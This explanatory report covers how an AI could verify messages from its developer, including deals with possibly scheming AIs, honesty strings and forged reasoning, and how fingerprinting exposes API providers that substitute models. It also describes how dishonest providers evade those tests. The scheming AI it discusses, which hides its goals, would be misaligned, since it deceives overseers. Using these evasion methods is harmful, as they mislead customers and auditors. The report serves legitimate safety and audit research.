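Much of the writing on this problem is motivated by the possibility that future AI systems may have goals their developers didn't intend. Some researchers would like to offer such a system money or computing time in return for evidence of those goals, but the AI would have to believe the offer. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that an AI that doubts a promise will need better terms. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the offer is real, a promise of $4,000 is worth only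 $1,000 to it.

### The argument from total control

The case that a model can't verify its developer goes like this:

1. A model's response depends only on its weights, its input and chance.
2. Whoever runs the model can write any part of the input, including its instructions, its apparent history and the output of a tool that checks signatures.
3. That person can therefore imitate any input that a genuine message from the developer would produce.
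4. If the weights contain something that would expose the imitation, that person can change them.
5. The model will therefore respond to the imitation as it would to the genuine message, so it can't accept one and reject the other.

Step 3 doesn't always follow from step 2. The thief can type any characters he likes, but he doesn't know which ones make a valid signature. If the model could check the signature without a tool, he would need the developer's private key to forge one.

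Each of the main proposals denies one of the first steps:

| Proposal | Step it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public key learned in training | 3 | Only the developer can sign |
| A phrase reserved for the truth | 2 | A filter removes the phrase from other people's messages |
| Public commitments | 3 | A convincing imitation would cost too much |

All three also fail if step 4 is true, because someone who can retrain the model can give it a new key, a new phrase or a false memory of a promise. The developer can always do this. It also holds the private key, so a signature can't show the model whether its developer is sincere or running a test.

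### A signature checked in the model's own reasoning

A developer could repeat its public key in the training data until the model memorised it. The model would then check signatures by doing the arithmetic itself. Finnveden (2025) considered this idea in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* but knew of no scheme that a language model could carry out without external tools, and so set it aside. If the model needs tools, protecting them from tampering is probably about as hard as filtering a reserved phrase out of its input.

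Checking a typical 2,048-bit RSA signature takes 17 multiplications of 617-digit numbers, each followed by a division that keeps the result from growing. Using the method taught in school, each multiplication takes about 380,000 single-digit multiplications. If the divisions take as many steps, the whole check needs about 13 million. A model that got each step right 99.9999 per cent of the time would complete the check without an error about twice in a million attempts.

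No published test appears to have had a general-purpose model check such a signature without tools. The closest evidence comes from shorter calculations. *Sketchpad* (2026) describes a small model built for exact arithmetic and compares it with ten other models on 220 sums and products. The best of the ten got 217 right, but the longest products involved 20-digit numbers, which need only 400 single-digit products. The few wrong answers gave no sign of being wrong, so a model would have no warning that its check had failed. Length is also a problem, since *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens of reasoning on a single calculation.

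A hash is much easier to calculate. By a rough count, SHA-256, a common hash function, needs about 50,000 single-bit operations for a short message. Even so, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) cites work that found language models "fundamentally unable" to simulate MD5, an older hash function.

"Fundamentally" seems too strong. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* shows how to set the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that it computes a hash function. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that runs ordinary computer programs for millions of steps without calling a tool. A developer could perhaps build a signature checker into a model in a similar way, but a model won't acquire one just by reading about cryptography.

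Even a perfect checker would give limited protection against someone who stole the weights. The weights would contain only the public key, so the thief couldn't sign new messages as the developer. But he could retrain his copy to trust a key of his own, or interrupt the model and write "the signature is valid" into its reasoning. The experiments with forged reasoning showed that models can treat such text as a conclusion they have already reached.

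A leaked private key would be worse, because every copy of the model would accept the thief's messages as the developer's. The developer could announce that it had cancelled the key, but whoever runs a copy could block the announcement from reaching that copy.

### A phrase reserved for the truth

Finnveden prefers what he calls an "honesty string". The developer picks a string of characters and promises never to lie to its models in a conversation that contains it. Models learn about the promise from their training data. The developer's software removes the string from everyone else's messages, so a model that sees it can infer that the developer allowed it through.

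*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a company could use a pair of tags to mark the start and end of each statement it vouches for. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and the company would log every use and review the logs each quarter. It would also filter the tags out of messages from users and internal tools, and train its models to reject lookalikes with different spacing or capitalisation.

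Unlike a code word, the phrase doesn't have to be secret, because a leak does no harm if the filter works. But the filter has to cover every route into the model, and an attacker might put the phrase in a picture or split it between two emails. Forethought leaves open whether a company should publish its tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also help anyone who found a way around the filter.

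Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computer, where no filter stops them from typing the phrase and following it with any lie. The model's training would then make it easier to deceive than if the phrase had never existed. The same problem arises with models that anyone can download. Where a company can't enforce the policy well, Forethought recommends that it train its models to know this.

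Replay is also easy once a message gets past the filter. The phrase is the same every time and isn't tied to the words around it, so someone can reuse a genuine statement or attach the phrase to a new one.

The developer could instead keep the phrase secret and publish only its hash, which a model could check the phrase against when the developer used it. Forethought notes that a model can't easily do this check without a tool, and that the developer could fake the tool's answer. Anyone who read a conversation containing the phrase would also learn it, so the developer would need a new phrase for each use.

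### Promises that would be expensive to fake

Public commitments give a model a different kind of evidence. If a company announces that it will keep its promises to AI systems, people will discuss the announcement online, and some of those discussions will end up in later models' training data. Finnveden suggests that a capable model might recognise the discussions as genuine because the company could hardly have invented them all. The model could also browse the web for confirmation. A determined attacker could pause the model after every search and fabricate a suitable page, but that would be harder than preparing one set of false documents.

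*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* takes this reasoning further. An AI that does AI research inside a company needs accurate knowledge of the field, including how well people can plant false beliefs in models. It could use that knowledge to estimate the cost of faking the evidence for an offer. If faking the evidence would cost more than keeping the promise, the offer is probably real.

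Someone could also plant the knowledge behind the estimate, or falsify the experiments the AI ran to check it. *A taxonomy* accepts this, but argues that having to keep all the lies consistent would make the deception harder. It also concedes that current AI systems have no secure source of information at any stage of training or use. Researchers can already plant plausible false beliefs fairly well by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents, and this seems to work at least as well on larger models.

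According to *A taxonomy*, an AI can ignore the possibility that it is completely deluded, because nothing it did would then improve its situation. This may be reasonable for an AI weighing an offer made to it, but it is poor advice for the import business's agent. The supplier files are real even if every message about them is false, so refusing to send them would protect the business.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) proposes a way to reduce how much an AI must trust the company. An AI can't sign an enforceable contract, so the company would sign contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. If the AI did safe and useful work, the company would pay those people, and they could sue if it refused. They would promise to spend the money as the AI asks, but no court would enforce that promise, so the AI would still have to trust them to keep it.

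A reader objected that the AI could hardly verify that the contracts existed, because the company might be faking its whole environment. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution, but expected it to be less serious for an AI that moves freely around the internet than for one that receives only filtered text. Nardo's comparison was that a video call from a trusted person is harder to fake than an email. Face-swapping software now works on live calls, which weakens the comparison, but faking a whole internet is still much harder.

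Public commitments also can't verify identity, because training data can show that a developer made a promise but not that the developer is the one writing now. A thief running a stolen copy could say, "You know that we honour our agreements," and the model's training data would support the claim. A public commitment contains no secret that could leak, but a thief could in effect replay an old promise by citing one that the developer withdrew after the model's training cutoff.

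An AI may accept an offer it can't check. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a deal if it objected openly to a task instead of misleading them. The model accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. An impostor who used the same words might have got the same response, although the experiment didn't test this.

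### Who wrote it, when and for whom

Suppose the developer really does sign the message "Send your records to the investigator at this address" for one agent during an incident in March. In December, the thief takes over the investigator's address and shows the message to the import business's agent. The signature is still valid, even though the message is nine months old and was meant for a different agent.

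Providers of AI models have had a similar problem. Some return a model's private reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted blocks, which the software can send back later in the conversation. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the provider rejects altered blocks, but that the software can replay unaltered ones. Willison (2026) reports research showing that blocks from three large providers also worked in other sessions, for other users and with other models. The encryption protected each block's content but did not tie the block to its original conversation.

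Adding the recipient, the date and a nonce to the signed message, as in the payment exchange, works for an ordinary program that has its own clock and a record of used nonces. But a model learns its name and today's date from its input, so the thief can tell the agent that the month is March and that it is the agent under investigation.

The stranger can also defeat the nonce. If he saves the model's exact state just after it issues a nonce, he can restore that state at any time and present the old reply again. Each time, the model will find the nonce correct and unused. So a model that could do the arithmetic might be able to confirm who wrote a message even if a stranger controlled its input. To know that the message was fresh and meant for it, the model would also need a clock or counter that the stranger couldn't reset.

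Past conversations can be edited too. *Proposal for cryptographic method to rigorously verify LLM* responds to a demonstration in which someone confused a model by rewriting its earlier replies. It proposes that outside software sign every turn. That would help someone auditing the conversation later, but the model would again have to trust the software about whether the turns were genuine.

### Should developers build such a channel?

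Forethought argues for a trusted channel because, by default, models can't tell whether they are talking to their developer or to a customer pretending to be the developer. Developers also regularly lie to models in safety tests, so a model has good reason to doubt a sincere offer. With a trusted channel, a developer could pay an AI for evidence of its own bad behaviour, ask whether it objects to how people are using it, or tell one copy what another has agreed to. If developers started using the channel early, later models would have a longer record to judge.

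The developer would have to give up tests that feed a model lies marked with the honesty string, because that model could then no longer trust the string. Finnveden expects developers to choose, for each model, between testing it against every plausible lie and being able to communicate with it credibly, though he thinks few models will need both.

A trusted channel would also be very valuable to an impostor, because the model has learned to believe whoever gets through. A model without such a channel can doubt every message sent in its developer's name. One of Nardo's readers worried that research on credible promises would also make blackmail threats more credible.

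The danger is smaller if a message through the channel can inform the model but can't authorise anything. An impostor who got the phrase past the filter could then convince the agent that the owner had approved a payment, but the payment program would still require her signature. The channel also makes more sense for models that run only on the developer's servers than for models anyone can download, because the developer can't filter or log what happens on other people's machines.

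Finnveden also proposes a measure that would work even if the argument from total control is right. The developer would promise to compensate an AI that suffers for having helped people, especially if someone had deceived it, and would keep the model's weights so that it could do so later. An AI that believed this promise would have less need to verify each offer, but the promise would not protect the owner of the import business from losing her supplier files.

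## Can you find out which model is answering by questioning it?

If the owner of the import business suspects that her agent's app runs a cheaper model than the one she pays for, the obvious thing to do is ask the model which one it is.

### Asking the model its name

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their programming interfaces. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8 per cent) named the exact model. Another 56.4 per cent were right but incomplete, giving only the company, for example, and 35.6 per cent were wrong. A quarter of all the answers named another company's model. Asking again doesn't help, because models can repeat the same wrong answer. In all ten of their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5.

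A model cannot read its identity from its weights. When asked which model it is, it answers as it would any other question, from patterns it learned in training and from the text in its input, and either can lead to a wrong answer.

Training data contains a lot of text by and about other companies' models. When Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to say that OpenAI had developed it, iFlytek blamed widely used training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this confusion in seven of 27 models. These models' other answers differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be, so the researchers concluded they were not copies.

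Developers also sometimes train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) suspect that this can lead a model to adopt the stronger model's name. They asked 16 models questions about identity hidden in stories, puzzles and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. That share fell from 61 to 11 per cent between two versions of Kimi, perhaps because the developer had trained the newer one to give the right name.

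The input is even easier to change. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use made every substitute model claim the advertised name. The wording of the question alone can also produce a false answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Gemini was asked which version of Claude it was, it typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it.

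The name a model gives therefore doesn't show whether the app is serving the model it advertises. A customer who was paying for Claude Sonnet 5 and read "I am GPT-5" could have wrongly accused a provider that was serving the right model.

Even false answers can be useful, though. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) point out in *LLMmap* that models often invent an answer when asked about the size of their training set, and that different versions tend to invent different ones. If a tester knows what the genuine model usually makes up, getting the same answer from the app is evidence that the app runs that model.

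### Comparing answers with the genuine model's

Identifying a model from patterns in its answers is called model fingerprinting. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose questions that different models answer differently.
2. Ask the genuine model each question several times and count its answers.
3. Ask the service the same questions, with the same settings and in new conversations.
4. Calculate how well the service's answers fit the genuine model's.

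The second step needs repetition because one model can give several answers to the same question.

Small changes to a question can make it much better at telling models apart. Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose the most iconic symbol of Africa from a list of animals, and all four chose the lion every time. When the question was just to choose an African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times out of 20 and Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the zebra 17 times. Pasquini and colleagues add that a good question should also get similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings, since the tester usually can't see these.

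Evidence about which model is answering builds up with each answer. Suppose a service runs either model A or model B. When asked for a random number, A answers "42" 30 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time (these figures are invented). An answer of "42" is three times as likely from A, so it triples the odds in A's favour. Any other answer is slightly more likely from B (90 per cent against 70), so it lowers those odds by about a fifth.

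Taking logarithms lets the tester add up the evidence instead of multiplying it. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. If the service really runs A, each answer adds on average

0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.154 nats

in favour of A. Thirty answers add about 4.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of e⁴·⁶, or about 100 to 1.

This is the result when "42" comes up nine times in 30, which is A's average. In about 16 per cent of such tests, A would give that answer six times or fewer, and the odds would be less than 2 to 1. The calculation considers only A and B. A third model that says "42" as often as A would pass this test just as often, so testers ask many different questions.

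### One-word answers

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) applies this arithmetic to 94 real models. The test uses up to 96 requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models share many answers, but each has some unusual ones that it repeats. For example, a model that answers "petrichor" when most answer "lavender" will probably do so again.

Parikh first collected up to eight answers to each question from each model. The score of a candidate model is then the sum, over all the service's answers, of

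ln[(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many answers it gave to that question, and V is the number of different answers the models gave between them, plus one. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. The 0.1 prevents a single odd answer from ruling a model out. If N is 8 and V is 21, an answer the candidate gave all eight times gets a probability of 80 per cent, and one it never gave gets 1 per cent.

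With one answer to each of ten questions, this method picked the right model 54.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92.5 per cent with 40 questions and 98.4 per cent with all 96. A random guess would be right 1.1 per cent of the time. In a blind test on ten models from another provider, the method identified all ten models.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asks fewer kinds of question but repeats them more. It uses ten tasks, such as naming a random city or flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

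Bruckner measures how far apart two sets of answers are on a scale from 0, for identical, to 1, for no overlap. The typical distance for a single task was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. A tester accepts the service's claim if the average distance between its answers and the genuine model's is below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more substitutes but rejects more honest services, so Bruckner reports the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common.

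Using each answer's probability works better than measuring distance when there are few answers. On the same 40 answers, one per question, Parikh's score was right 92 per cent of the time and a distance like Bruckner's was right 65 per cent of the time, because a single answer is little evidence of how often a model gives each answer.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A service can also run an altered version of the right model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) proposes detecting this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

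They ask both the genuine model and the service to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, ten times each. They measure the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token, or the same character if the service doesn't reveal its tokens. From these counts they estimate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = S(genuine, genuine) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(genuine, service)

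S is the average similarity of two continuations of the same fragment. Suppose two continuations from the genuine model match at 20 positions on average, as do two from the service. If one from the model and one from the service also match at 20 positions on average, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 15, it is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10.

Two sets of outputs from the same model will rarely have an MMD of exactly zero, because outputs vary by chance. The tester therefore draws two sets from the genuine model many times and records the MMD each time. If the service's MMD is larger than 95 per cent of these, the tester rejects the claim that the service is running the genuine model. The tester will wrongly reject about 5 per cent of honest services.

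The table compares the methods. LLMmap uses longer questions and a trained classifier, and CAPTA uses multiple-choice questions.

| Study | Requests to the service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 8 | Right model out of 42 more than 95% of the time |
| Yan and colleagues | 10 | Right model out of 25 in 99.0% of tests |
| Parikh | 40 | Right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests |
| Bruckner | About 120 | 10.6% of each kind of error |
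| Bruckner | 240 | 9.5% of each kind of error |
| Bruckner | About 600 | 7.3% of each kind of error |
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Detects a typical alteration 77.4% of the time |

These figures don't show which method is best, because the tasks differ. The methods in the first three studies pick a model from a list, and their answers can be badly wrong if the real one isn't on it. Parikh's method, for example, assigns an unknown model to its nearest relative. Gao and colleagues' test needs no list, but it can't identify what the service is running instead. Its 77.4 per cent detection rate is also for subtle changes, such as storing the weights less precisely. Complete swaps were easier to catch, and the test detected all of them except some between members of the Llama family, which it caught about three times in four.

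### What audits of real services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the genuine model's, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A swapped model could explain this, but so could a different sampling setting, since Perplexity's continuations seemed less varied than the genuine ones.

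Unofficial services are riskier. People may turn to them because OpenAI doesn't offer direct access in some countries, including China and Russia, and official prices can be too high for students. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models like OpenAI's without saying how they get it. If a service ran a different model from the one it advertised, a paper that relied on it would attribute its results to the wrong model.

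Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on three of the services between September and December 2025. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 per cent) failed the LLMmap fingerprint check. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from its normal ones. To see how often the check makes mistakes, the researchers also ran it on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

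The fingerprint is less reliable for identifying which model the services were running instead. On two services, the model labeled "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. But those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and a model that small should have done far worse. The services may have switched between models, or LLMmap may have picked the nearest model on its list because the one actually running wasn't there. Model Equality Testing also flagged both endpoints, so they probably differed from the real GPT-5 in some way.

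Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam fell from 83.82 per cent on Google's own service to about 37 per cent on these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. They conclude that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" a model's identity. A customer who needs medical answers should therefore also test how accurate those answers are. Paying more doesn't protect the customer, because an endpoint's price didn't predict its loss of accuracy.

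Parikh's audit in October 2026 found much better results on OpenRouter, a more open marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Of 96 endpoints, covering 13 models with downloadable weights, 92 matched the advertised model. The two audits covered different kinds of service and different models, so the better results don't mean that substitution has become rarer since 2025.

One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a substitution. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 candidates. When Parikh asked the endpoint for its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three replies. Providers charge by the token, and models divide text into tokens differently. The endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, which are Gemma 4's exact counts. Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving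 Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

The name the model gave itself was useful here because it matched two other kinds of evidence. On its own, it would have been as weak a piece of evidence as Claude Sonnet 5's claim to be GPT-5.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Another of Parikh's exceptions had a harmless explanation. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but it was answering without reasoning first. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other providers of K2.5, their endpoints also looked like K2.

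Quantization is a common cause of smaller differences. A provider can store each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run, but this slightly changes the answers. Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint if it matched the genuine model in either of two common number formats. Whether a more heavily compressed version is still the same model depends on what the provider promised. In 2024, only two of the nine companies disclosed any such changes.

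System prompts also change the answers. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." lowered Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model a name and personality lowered it by 9 to 16. The tester may not know a prompt is there. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7, so either Grok's developer or OpenRouter was probably adding a long text to every request. System prompts affect equality tests more than fingerprints. In a study Parikh cites, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected 67 per cent of honest models after a provider had added a prompt.

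A long conversation can have the same effect. Tian found that Gemma 3 27B usually chose 3 as a random digit in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. Tian also used Model Equality Testing to compare nine models' answers in long conversations with the same models' answers in new ones. The test wrongly rejected each model in at least 55 per cent of trials.

Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model several times and ranking the service's reply among the official ones by how typical it is of that model. If the service is using the official model, its reply is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. With four official replies, it would come last by chance one time in five, and last in four rankings in a row one time in 625. In a test on two closed models, this method wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of conversations with the official model and caught 81 per cent of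 those with a substitute. For Claude Sonnet, the 16 official replies cost about $0.45.

A model's answers can vary even when nobody has changed anything. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly alter the calculations. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with random sampling turned off. Differences in providers' equipment and software add to the variation. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found that ten differed more than some pairs of unrelated models do.

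A tester can allow for all this by collecting genuine answers in several formats and from several trusted providers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to account for the many legitimate ways to run one model. The test kept false alarms within its target on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and could detect 10 per cent substitution with a few hundred requests.

### Closed models and silent updates

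All these methods need answers from the genuine model. The weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude are secret, unlike Llama's, so the tester has to get these answers from the developer's own service or an authorised cloud provider and trust that they are genuine. An audit of a reseller can then show only that the reseller's model behaves like the one the developer is serving now.

If a developer changes a model without announcing it, outsiders have no original to compare it with. Parikh found a possible example in Mistral's own service, where the model sold as Mistral Small 3.2 looked most like a newer Mistral release in two of three tests. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the old name, but the service also seemed to add a short text to every request, which could have changed the right model's answers. It is still unclear which explanation is correct, and the number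 of tokens billed doesn't help because both releases divide text into tokens in the same way.

Companies can also hide the origins of their closed models. Writer, a US company, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model. Bruckner found that its answers differed from those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B no more than two halves of one model's answers typically differ from each other, and Parikh also paired the two models by questioning them. Writer may have built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, but similar answers don't prove it, and outsiders can't check without the weights.

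A customer can at least find out whether a model has changed since she started using it. Gao and colleagues suggest saving a service's answers and comparing later ones with them, which doesn't require the weights or the developer's help. This works best if an unchanged model keeps giving similar answers, and the limited evidence so far suggests that it does. Parikh asked 14 models the same 31 questions again a few weeks to three months later, and the models' most common answers were the same 89 per cent of the time. Bruckner warns that testers need to collect new reference answers after each update, and has not measured changes over many months.

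The owner of the import business could ask her agent 40 one-word questions on the day she sets it up and again every month. She should use a new conversation each time and turn off the agent's memory, since earlier messages can affect the answers. If the answers changed a lot, she would know that something was different, but not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or the reasoning setting. She could then check the provider's release notes or ask its support staff.

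Her questions would probably not reveal an added instruction to pay a certain account, because that instruction might not change which bird or city the model names. A copycat app that runs the genuine model would also pass, even though it has no connection to her agent. A dishonest provider that recognises the questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

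## Can a dishonest provider pass these tests?

A provider that wants to cheat can read the same papers as its customers, and it has a financial motive to do so. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.10 for Qwen3.5-9B. A provider that charged for Opus but served Qwen could keep almost all of the difference.

A dishonest provider can avoid getting caught in three ways. It can recognise the test questions and use the expensive model only for those, use the cheap model for only some of the replies, or train the cheap model to answer as the expensive one would.

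### Recognising the questions

A test question such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." looks nothing like an import business's other messages, so a dishonest provider could detect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare each request with a list of known test questions, either word for word or by similarity, and send any match to the genuine model.

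Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tried this with a small program that separates LLMmap's fingerprinting questions from ordinary chat. Without the program, Qwen2 1.5B passed as the larger Qwen2 7B in 4 per cent of checks. With it, the service passed in 70 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the real Qwen2 7B. The program made no difference to a writing-style test, because that test uses ordinary chat questions, which the program can't single out.

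Rewording a test's questions makes them a little harder for a dishonest provider to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that identifies models by asking for random strings of digits. The researchers built a filter that caught all 13 obvious requests and three of four disguised ones. A second filter, which looked for replies made up only of 0s and 1s, missed every reply when the request asked for the digits inside a line of a made-up device log. Eight of those replies were still enough to pick the right model out of five every time. To catch such requests, a provider would need software that understands what a request is for, but a language model can do that. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call such a provider the main threat they haven't solved.

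### Substituting only some of the replies

Suppose the provider uses the cheap model for a random 5 per cent of replies. If a tester collects 50 replies, the chance that at least one comes from the cheap model is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This helps only if the tester can recognise that reply. Let ε be the share of replies that the provider substitutes, and q the chance that a substitute reply gives itself away. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the chance of at least one giveaway in m replies is

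1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ

If a provider substitutes 5 per cent of its replies, a test of 50 replies has a 92 per cent chance of detecting at least one substitute when every substitute is detectable. The chance falls to 72 per cent if half of them are detectable and 22 per cent if a tenth are.

Genuine replies can look odd too. If 1 per cent of them do, about 40 per cent of honest providers will give at least one odd reply in 50. A tester who treated a single odd reply as proof of dishonesty would wrongly accuse those providers.

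The number of replies a tester needs depends on how the two models differ. If the cheap model often writes things that the genuine one almost never would, halving the share of replies that come from the cheap model roughly doubles the number needed. In a comparison of commercial models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin typically needed about 8 replies when 40 per cent were substituted and 64 when 5 per cent were. If the models give the same answers in slightly different proportions, halving the share quadruples the number needed.

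Those figures don't include a strict limit on false alarms. With such a limit, a version of the test that used 80 replies caught 30 per cent substitution 85 per cent of the time on average. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were hard to tell apart.

The formula also assumes that the provider chooses a model separately for each reply. A provider might instead switch to the cheap model for a few minutes when its machines are busy. In a simulation with 30 per cent substitution, detection fell from 100 to 77 per cent when the substitutes came in runs of about 16. Fifty questions sent within one minute could easily miss every run, so a tester should spread them over several days.

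A provider that substitutes only 5 per cent of its replies to avoid detection can save at most 5 per cent of its running costs.

### Substitutes that behave almost the same

Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of test on a milder form of cheating, in which the provider runs the advertised model but stores its weights less precisely. They compressed Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to eight bits per weight, then trained classifiers on 10,000 answers per version to tell the compressed models from the originals. The classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Classifiers of this type are right about 98 per cent of the time when the models are unrelated.

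Benchmark tests didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, can blame a slightly low score on it.

Model Equality Testing had some success with the larger models, but only when most of the replies came from the compressed version. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the replies from that version, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

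They also turned off random sampling and compared commercial services' answers with those from their own copies of two models. Across 100 questions, the answers never matched exactly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider is dishonest. The most sensitive evidence was the probability that a model assigned to each token. But these probabilities vary slightly with the hardware, and the provider can stop supplying them. The tester also needs the model's weights to check them.

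Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test works reliably on every service against a determined provider. They saw more promise in attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the model it has loaded.

Their evidence is strongest for eight-bit compression, which usually does the customer little harm. Heavier compression can be easier to catch. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared a four-bit version of Qwen3 4B with the 16-bit original, they recognised every reply to a request for random bits. For the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, they recognised about a third.

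### Training a cheap model to give the expected answers

Zhang, Li and Wang also tested a more ambitious attack, called GhostPrint. They assume the provider knows how the test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. This is reasonable, because customers can't check a test whose method is secret.

The attack works like this:

1. The provider asks the expensive model many questions of the kind the test uses.
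2. It trains the cheap model to give the same answers. To save money, it leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small set of extra ones.
3. It has the cheap model write several answers to each question, and uses its own copy of the test to pick the one most like the expensive model's.
4. It trains the cheap model again with those answers included.

Zhang, Li and Wang describe the cost as low but don't put a price on it. The training took two passes over a set of between 640 and about 8,000 questions. The table shows how often each cheap model passed as the expensive one before and after training, with the expensive model's own pass rate in brackets:

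| Cheap model posing as expensive one | LLMmap | Writing-style classifier | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
| Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

The small Gemma passed LLMmap more often than the model it was imitating did. But each figure after training is the best of six versions of the attack, and no single version did that well on every test. The Gemma that passed LLMmap 95 per cent of the time passed Model Equality Testing only 13 per cent of the time. A combined version, built to pass all three tests, passed LLMmap 77 to 86 per cent of the time, the writing-style test 51 to 58 per cent and Model Equality Testing 17 to 53 per cent.

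Imitating another company's model was harder in some ways. A small Gemma model imitating Qwen2 7B passed the writing-style classifier 95 per cent of the time but never passed LLMmap.

The tests were also much shorter than usual. LLMmap judged each answer separately, and Model Equality Testing got only ten answers to one question. With 1,000 answers, Model Equality Testing caught every imitator. Zhang, Li and Wang consider that many answers too expensive for regular use, but in *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the price of their own 1,000-request test at less than a dollar.

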